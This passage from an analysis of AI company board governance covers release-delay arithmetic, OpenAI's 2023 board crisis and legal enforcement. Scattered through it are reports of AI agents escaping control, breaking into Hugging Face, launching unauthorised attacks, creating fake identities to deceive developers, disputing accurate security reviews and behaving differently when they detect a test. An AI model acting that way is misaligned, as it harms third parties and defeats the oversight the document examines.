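OpenAI's mission-only clause changes the calculation again, because it bars the directors from counting either the $800 million or the company's own $10 billion loss. Only the harm to outsiders remains, and the delay would save them $1.35 billion in the first case and $180 million in the second. With no cost to weigh against it, any delay that reduced the risk even slightly would look worthwhile, and the company would never release anything.

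But the mission also gives the directors a reason to release the model, because a delay withholds its benefits from people who could use it. Suppose that in those eight weeks, researchers and other users would get $240 million of benefit from the model beyond what existing models could give them. The directors would still delay in the first case, where the delay saves outsiders $1.35 billion, but not in the second, where it saves them only $180 million.

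| | Risk falls from 2% to 0.5% | Risk falls from 1% to 0.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected saving for the company | $150 million | $20 million |
| Expected saving for outsiders | $1.35 billion | $180 million |
| Ordinary corporation: company's saving against $800 million | Release | Release |
| Balance that counts all losses equally: both savings against $800 million | Delay | Release |
| Mission-only clause: outsiders' saving against $240 million of lost benefits | Delay | Release |

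These are only the answers that the sums favour, because each mandate leaves the directors a good deal of discretion.

The directors should also check whether they need all eight weeks. Safety work often achieves most at the start because engineers fix the worst faults first. Suppose the first two weeks cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and the next six cut it to 0.5%. At $100 million a week, the first two weeks cost $200 million and save society an expected $1 billion. The next six cost $600 million and save only an expected $500 million. A board that counts everyone's losses should therefore approve a two-week delay and then reassess, even though an eight-week delay would also be better than releasing the model immediately.

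A limited release might be better still. If fifty vetted customers used the model during the eight weeks, the company might keep $300 million of the revenue while adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. Society would then gain $1.4 billion at a cost of $500 million. The net gain would be $900 million, compared with $800 million from the two-week delay and $700 million from the full eight-week delay.

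These sums have serious weaknesses. The 2% is a judgement, so the board should get estimates from at least two people who haven't seen each other's. The $800 million overstates society's loss if customers buy a similar model from a rival, and understates it if they have no good alternative. An average is also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion, but a society can recover from the certain loss much more easily. For risks to thousands of lives, the board should set a maximum probability that it won't exceed for any amount of revenue, and use the arithmetic only for models below that limit.

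### "Others will ship anyway"

Executives often argue that a delay protects nobody because a rival will soon release a similar model. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere next week, the delay prevents less harm than calculated. In the first example, an eight-week delay is no longer justified if rivals' models would cause just under half of the harm anyway, because society's saving then falls below $800 million.

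Whether a rival would cause the same harm anyway depends on the source of the harm. Someone who wants to write malicious software can switch to another developer's model. But if the danger is that the model itself deceives its users or exceeds its permissions, a rival's model won't cause the same harm unless it has similar faults. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's tests for such faults, so the argument that a rival would cause the harm anyway would have been weak there. That argument would also have been weak for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because no rival was about to cause that break-in.

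Executives also argue more broadly that a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence over the technology. Anthropic adopted this reasoning when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to stop training or releasing a model that lacked the required safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and drops the unconditional commitment to stop. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

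The revision has some merit, because a company that would abandon an absolute promise under pressure gives the public false confidence by making it. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular risk reports, some of which need the approval of its board and trust. But the company itself judges whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant, and people who want to sell a model can nearly always find a rival that might be ahead. Directors have also lost a rule they could have cited to end an argument, so they now have to win each argument on the facts of the case.

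The main flaw in the argument that rivals will release anyway is that every developer can use it. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to Google, and all of them to Chinese developers. If they all accept the argument, none will wait, even if each would prefer that they all did. An early release may also lead rivals to shorten their own testing to catch up, so a director who treats rivals' launch dates as fixed is ignoring the company's effect on them.

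Recent evidence on whether rivals take advantage of a delay is mixed. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson, who also thought that Google, SpaceX and Meta had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities when it reached a similar point some months later. These cases show that a rival won't always release everything it can. Two cases don't prove that restraint spreads, though, and both companies had reason to fear being blamed for an attack.

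Developers could weaken the argument by agreeing on when to wait. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. OpenAI has since promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and wants international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to Condon, although President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes".

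Denis Newman-Griffis, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes. He wants governments to set enforceable rules instead. Competing companies may also break antitrust law if they agree to delay their products, so directors should get legal advice before making a private deal. A safer option is for a developer to publish the standard it will meet and challenge its rivals to adopt it.

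Until there are common rules, a board should accept the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway only if the executives name the rival, estimate when it will release its model, and explain which harms that model would cause regardless of what the company does. If the rival is ten weeks from launch, the company can delay by eight weeks and still release first. The directors should disregard the argument if nobody can estimate the rival's release date.

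### The record and the review

After Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching Challenger in 1986, NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. The document they faxed did not mention that their engineers still opposed the launch, and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the engineers' objections. A board should therefore record any objection with the decision, so that anyone who acts on the decision has to see the objection.

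The board's record of its decision needs only a page or two. It should set out the question, the options the directors considered, the estimates they relied on and how each director voted. Directors who disagreed should write down their reasons the same day, before anyone knows how the release turns out. The advisers should confirm that the record describes their position correctly. At OpenAI, the board may rely only on reasons that the mission-only clause allows, so if the record mentions disappointed customers, the chair should ask whether the board decided properly.

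Each decision also needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would change it. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is hard to check because it depends on how confident the executives feel. A better condition would name the safeguard and the test, for example that agents have no route to the internet and that an outside team has searched for one for a week without finding it.

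The review should use new tests rather than rely on those that revealed the problem because, as Barez pointed out, developers can train a model to do better on the old tests without correcting the underlying fault. The board should ask for the new tests to be written by people who didn't work on the fix and kept secret from those who did. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents at City St George's in London, warned that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave together. A model that customers will run in large groups should therefore also be tested in groups.

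A decision to release a model needs a review as much as a decision to delay one. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether it would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Its predecessor had tried this in 56% of the tests, but Astra never did, and OpenAI described it as the company's most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

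Both sets of results may be right, because the tests were different and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. But a director who had approved the release because of OpenAI's results would have good reason to reconsider. When the board approves a release, it should therefore name someone who can restrict or withdraw the model the same day, and list the findings that would require this. Without that list, the advisers would have to persuade the company to give up a product millions of people already use.

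## Making a board decision hold against employees and investors

A board needs other people to carry out its decisions, so it can have every legal power it needs and still have to give in if the engineers leave or a major supplier takes the other side. OpenAI's board had to give in this way in November 2023, when it took Sam Altman back as chief executive four days after dismissing him. Much of the early reporting relied on unnamed sources, but most of the main participants later testified under oath in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk lost in May 2026. The testimony and documents from the case give a much fuller account of the dismissal.

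### The board and its evidence

The nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, who owned no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The board governed the whole organisation, including the for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI (2023) described advancing the mission as the board's "fundamental governance responsibility".

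McCauley testified that the nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Piedmont Exedra. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and the directors came to believe that Altman did not. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about it.

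Other complaints involved safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told the board a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

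In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune (2024)).

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

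The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked her accounts with several of the people they were about. He had suggested that the directors interview some of them, but didn't know whether anyone had. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### Five days in November

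On Thursday, November 16, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then.

Altman testified that he warned the directors a blog post announcing his dismissal would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). In the post, the board explained that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. By that night, Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned. McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

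By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger. The talks soon ended, and he recalled practical obstacles as the reason.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. It also issued a second statement saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

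More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them, as Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning.

On November 21, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Sutskever told the court that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra).

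### Where the resistance got its strength

Employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His dismissal put that sale in doubt. The sale went ahead a few months after he came back.

Employees who quit normally lose their unvested shares, which makes a threat of mass resignation hard to believe. Microsoft removed most of that loss for OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team, including matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages more than $30 million per employee, although senior staff would have received far more than most.

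Money was not the only reason employees signed, though. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety (Sarkari Forms). *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares, yet he had voted for the dismissal. The letter showed that almost everyone wanted to avoid the company's collapse, but not that almost everyone trusted Altman.

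Microsoft had no seat on the board and no evident right to choose the chief executive, but its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over certain "Major Decisions", including mergers. If that right still applied in 2023, Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger with Anthropic, one of the directors' few alternatives. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI's staff could have continued similar work at Microsoft.

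Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. When Altman sent Nadella possible names, Nadella rejected some of them, which GeekWire called "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified at trial that he had opposed two candidates because of their ties to competitors, that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them (GeekWire). Neither candidate joined the board. But Microsoft couldn't dictate who joined. Of the 14 people it suggested, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann became a director, and that was months later.

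The directors' mandate did not settle how they should respond to these threats. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, because a nonprofit can decide that its company does more harm than good. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same technology in a corporation with no nonprofit above it. Directors have to consider what will happen to the mission if their decision fails, even if they ignore investors' profits.

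### Safety, commerce and trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry, notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

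That May, Toner and McCauley publicly defended their decision. Toner said the four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In The Economist, she and McCauley argued that AI companies shouldn't govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied there days later, Business Insider reported, citing the review and writing that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

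Toner described a loss of trust and WilmerHale found one, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. They differ over whether Altman's conduct justified it, and the published summary doesn't settle whether he had misled the directors. Murati's testimony supports the directors on one point. Altman testified that he was completely trustworthy and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz (2026)).

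The dismissal was only partly a conflict between safety and commerce. No safety adviser had asked the board to hold back a model, so the case is little evidence of how directors weigh a warning against lost revenue. Commercial interests mattered far more in the reversal than in the original decision. Safety mattered mainly because directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't rely on what they are told about them.

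David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had given him. Sutskever, whose memo discussed the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, admitted that he didn't know whether it had gone through the review.

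The legal scholar Jesse Fried judges the directors by the result. They thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run OpenAI safely, but he is still in charge and the directors most concerned about safety have gone (Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*). That description is fair, although nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not acted. The outcome is also a good reason for a board to prepare before starting such a fight.

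### Preparing for resistance

First, the board lacked evidence it could publish. Its case rested on many small incidents, described largely by one executive who did not want to defend the decision in public. Directors should get signed statements from people with first-hand knowledge and agree in advance which parts they may release. They should also hear the other side. According to Lopatto, Toner acknowledged at trial that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his account and that the board hadn't pulled their personnel files.

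Sutskever's fear that Altman would obstruct an inquiry was a real difficulty. A board with this problem can put the chief executive on paid leave for a few weeks while an outside lawyer investigates. Employees may still revolt, but they may find it easier to wait for a report than to accept an unexplained dismissal, and the board can reinstate the chief executive without resigning.

That lawyer should work for the board alone, since a company's general counsel normally reports to the chief executive. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". An experienced law firm would probably have insisted on interviews, the personnel files and a plan for the following week. A board should choose a firm before it needs one and make sure management can't stop payments to the firm.

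The board should give the successor more than one night's notice. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision and didn't seem to understand that her own support would help do so. According to Field, Toner said Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind". Before voting, directors should ask whether the successor will explain the decision to staff, and have a second candidate ready. If nobody credible will take the job on those terms, the decision probably won't hold.

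Important partners and senior staff also need an explanation before they choose sides. Nadella testified that he got no details about why the board had fired Altman and thought it "sort of amateur city as far as I was concerned" (Lopatto). The board could have briefed Nadella and a dozen research leaders within the same hour as Altman, giving them written reasons and a promise that their contracts and projects would continue. Telling Microsoft days earlier might have let Altman organise his defence sooner.

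The board should tell everyone else its reasons the same day. OpenAI's board first issued a statement so vague that employees had to guess what Altman had done, and he and Brockman were already calling them with a different story. Its second statement, two days later, was hardly more specific. A single documented example would have helped more than either statement. Someone also has to watch the reaction and answer questions. According to Calcalist, Sutskever deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first didn't know about the employee revolt.

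Finally, a board should know who could make its decision too expensive to keep. It can ask its lawyer for a list like this once a year, so that the request doesn't reveal a plan:

| Source of pressure | November 2023 | What directors should find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pending share sale | Staff stood to lose an imminent payout | Can the buyer withdraw, and could the sale finish first? |
| Unearned shares | Microsoft was ready to replace them | Who else could afford to, and can the company offer staff a reason to stay? |
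| Computing power | OpenAI depended on Microsoft | Can the supplier suspend service, and is there another one? |
| Technology licences | Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology | Could a partner continue the work without the company? |
| Approval rights | Microsoft could probably block a merger | Which of the board's fallback plans need someone's consent? |

Better preparation might not have saved the board's decision, because employees would still have wanted their payout and Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment. But several people crucial to the outcome, including Murati and Sutskever, had their own doubts about Altman, and the board gave them little help in defending its decision.

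### When the board only delays a product

Delaying a launch is much easier to defend than removing the chief executive, because the staff keep their leader and the board can point to test results instead of someone's character. A delay also costs each employee less. If an engineer owns $2 million in shares, cancelling a share sale puts the whole payout in doubt, whereas an eight-week delay that lowers the company's value by 3% costs the engineer $60,000 on paper. Few people would resign over that, particularly if the company may recover the loss after the launch.

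The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested met no pushback, according to its chair, but they don't show what would happen if a delay cost billions of dollars or lasted a year.

The main weakness of a delay is that the board depends on the chief executive to enforce it. A chief executive who disagrees can tell staff that the directors don't understand the technology, or quietly move people off the safety work that would end the delay. The chief executive might also threaten to resign, which would turn a dispute about one model into a dispute about who runs the company. A board should therefore have a successor in mind even if it doesn't want to replace the chief executive.

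Directors can make this less likely by asking the chief executive to announce the delay jointly with the head of safety, and by telling staff what has to happen before the launch. They could also protect bonuses that depend on the launch date, so that engineers don't lose money for fixing the problem.

### After a public listing

In a listed company, employees can usually sell their shares on the market once any initial restrictions end, so the board is less likely to face a single large payout that depends on its decision. But the share price gives everyone an immediate estimate of what the decision cost. A delay that might have caused weeks of private argument before the company was listed can now take billions off its value in a morning and reduce employees' savings too.

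The directors also have less freedom over what they tell people and when. A listed American company must report a chief executive's departure within four business days. Its lawyers will check every sentence of the explanation because investors can sue over misleading statements, and this checking encourages the kind of vague announcement that hurt OpenAI's board. Directors should therefore have the lawyers approve a specific announcement before the vote. They may also need a confidentiality agreement before they brief a business partner that owns shares in the company, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic.

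If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and its executives know this, the company must publicly describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sent about it. A director who has lost a vote on safety can therefore put the reasons on the public record by resigning, and that prospect may make the other directors take the objection more seriously.

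At Anthropic, public investors can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders, so a falling share price alone would not remove a director. A dispute with the founders would be a greater threat to directors. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave because they had no vote. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule its trust. If that reading is right, they could defeat the trust's directors legally, without anyone having to resign.

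## Checking and enforcing the board's duties from outside

Employees and investors can punish a board for holding a model back. Fewer people can act against a board that releases a model too readily, and most of them can do so only after something has gone wrong.

| Who can act | What they can enforce | What they can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholders | The directors' duties, on the company's behalf | Money for the company, governance changes, board minutes and papers |
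| Investors misled about safety | The truth of the company's statements | Compensation for their losses on the shares |
| People a model has injured | Their own legal rights | Compensation from the company |
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's restructuring agreements and the duties of its nonprofit's directors | Information, meetings and court orders |
| California's Attorney General | SB 53 and the state's business and nuisance laws | Penalties and court orders |
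| The European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, access to models, fines |

### What stockholders can do

A stockholder who thinks the directors ignored a warning can bring a derivative suit for breach of the oversight duty, however few shares they hold. But they must have owned shares when the breach happened, so someone who first bought Anthropic stock in the November 2026 offering can't sue over a decision the board made in October. Any money the suit recovers goes to the company. In the Boeing case, the insurers paid Boeing, and the families of people killed in the crashes had to bring their own claims.

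A stricter rule applies to claims that a PBC's directors balanced its three interests badly. Under section 367 of the Delaware statute, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, and two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each could meet that threshold together.

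OpenAI isn't listed, so the full 2% threshold applies. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. Only the nonprofit, Microsoft and a few other large investors own that much. Most of the nonprofit's board members are people it would be suing, and the other investors bought their stakes to make money.

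The threshold keeps out investors who fall below it, whether they want faster releases or more caution. Now that Anthropic is listed, a hedge fund angry about a delay can meet the threshold as easily as a charity that objects to a release. Neither would be likely to win if the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

A small stockholder in OpenAI might avoid Section 367's ownership threshold by relying on the mission-only clause. The section covers suits to enforce the balancing duty, whereas a suit claiming that directors considered profits in a safety decision would enforce the mission-only clause. No court has decided whether this argument works. The stockholder would also have to argue that the directors gave too much weight to stockholders' interests, which is an unusual complaint for a stockholder.

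OpenAI's investors have another power they could use against a cautious board. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, the stockholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit has 26% of the votes and opposes a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the nonprofit could appoint a replacement who shared the removed director's views.

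### Getting the company's records

Before suing, a stockholder usually asks to inspect the company's records under section 220 of the Delaware statute. The stockholder needs a proper purpose. Investigating suspected wrongdoing qualifies if some evidence supports the suspicion. Since the March 2025 amendments, the stockholder must also describe the purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask a court to order the inspection.

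The amendments list the records the stockholder can normally get, including minutes, the questionnaires in which directors disclose possible conflicts of interest, and materials the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken". If the directors did nothing after a safety briefing, the company could argue that the briefing materials fall outside that last category. The minutes should still show that the briefing took place, and if a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce something equivalent. To get anything beyond the list, such as emails, the stockholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

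Inspection is less useful at OpenAI because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit. An investor in the PBC can ask for the PBC's records and sometimes its subsidiaries', but the nonprofit is the PBC's parent, so the investor could probably see the SSC's papers only if the PBC's board had received copies. The nonprofit has no stockholders who could ask for them.

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so its investors face different rules. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that stockholders must own before they bring a derivative suit.

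### When safety statements mislead investors

Securities law forbids a developer to mislead investors about how careful it is, though it doesn't require the developer to be careful. Suppose a developer states in its prospectus that a board committee reviews every major release, but the committee has skipped several. People who bought shares in the offering could sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors would also be personally liable unless they could show that they had investigated reasonably and believed the statement. For most statements outside a prospectus, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result.

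Vague promises carry less legal risk for the company than specific ones. Courts generally treat "we take safety seriously" as a slogan that no sensible investor would rely on, whereas a claim about a named committee, a number of tests or a date can be proved false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, has punished misleading statements about physical safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle charges that after the first 737 MAX crash it had assured the public the plane was safe, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem.

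A frank warning to investors protects a company from claims that it hid a risk, even if the company does nothing about the danger. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. An investor who loses money in such an incident will struggle to make that claim against Anthropic.

### Why the public usually can't sue the board

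The people a bad release would harm most usually can't enforce the directors' duties, because directors owe those duties to the company and its stockholders. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage the agents did, but it couldn't ask a court to find that the SSC had met too rarely. OpenAI's nonprofit owes duties to the public, but the attorneys general normally enforce them.

There are good reasons for this. If anyone affected by a model could sue the developer's directors, patients waiting for a medical tool might sue over a delay, and people afraid of the tool might sue over its release. But an injured person can usually claim compensation only after the injury. The prospect of such claims does little to deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for, the kind Anthropic warned its investors about.

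In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies admit their models could cause catastrophes and yet have no reliable way to control them. The complaint lists incidents at several developers, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

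The groups don't have to show that any director breached a duty, but they must show that they lost money or property, because California limits private suits under this law to people who have. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice, which may help them. Suing five developers together also helps, because an order that bound them all would weaken each company's argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway. But a judge may be reluctant to supervise most of an industry based on its executives' predictions.

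### California's and Delaware's hold over OpenAI

The attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than over other developers because it has a nonprofit parent. They can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, such neglect could in principle include failing to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or a decision by the SSC to let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

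The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its own power over the PBC's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start if the notice leaves out material facts. The Attorney General can hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum doesn't give the office a veto, but three weeks is enough time to ask a court to step in.

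None of this applies to an ordinary model release, for which the Attorney General depends mainly on meetings. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The SSC, which can halt a model, has no such obligation, but the Attorney General's office could ask for the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, when it helps set the agenda. Even so, the agents' first known escape, in late May 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in, in mid-July, could both have fallen between two quarterly meetings.

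The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. California also made its approval conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts. If OpenAI had withheld something important about its safety practices, the state could argue that it was free to challenge the restructuring again. But a court would hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors have since relied on.

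*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Appointing Paul Christiano raised the number of directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board to two out of 11. The review criticizes OpenAI for waiting until about six weeks before the deadline to do this. That complaint is weak because the agreement set the deadline, but the complaint about the other nine directors is stronger.

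### The missing mission report

OpenAI's PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. There was no sign of it by early December. The memorandum doesn't give a calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late, but the Attorney General could reasonably ask for it now.

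When the report comes, it may not reveal much about the SSC, because the memorandum doesn't require the report to mention it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models and what staff and money it has. The campaign also wants to know whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer and whether the SSC's rights will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), which gives investors a reason to ask the same questions.

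### Penalties in California and rules in Europe

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they make sure staff carry it out, and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a serious incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

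At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine that size won't change a decision about a major launch, although the state could claim several violations and the publicity might cost more than the fine. A developer can also avoid penalties by promising less. If its framework commits it only to "consider" outside testing, it can hardly break that promise. A board should therefore check what management has left out of a proposed framework, and ask for a reason whenever a new version is weaker than the old one. SB 53 already requires the company to publish its justification for a material change.

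The European Union goes further into how a company divides responsibility. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assign four jobs:

- overseeing the company's handling of severe risks, which can go to a board committee or an independent council
- managing those risks, which goes to senior executives
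- supporting and monitoring that work, led by an executive who doesn't run the business activities that create the risks
- checking independently that the system works, through internal or external audit

Each needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The third job is the most relevant to safety advisers because it prevents the only senior person monitoring the risk from also being responsible for the launch. OpenAI's SSC fits the first job well on paper, but it is much less clear whether it has the resources specified in the code.

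The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, 3% would be about $2 billion. A fine that size is large enough for a board to take seriously, but the company pays it, and the Commission doesn't replace the directors.

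### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He did not claim breach of the restructuring agreement or seek penalties under SB 53.

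California Attorney General Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments, although it knows the models can behave deceptively and destructively. OpenAI told the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but the complaint alleges that it broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face. Bonta attributes this to a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, which makes the allegation as much about management and the board as about engineering.

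Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

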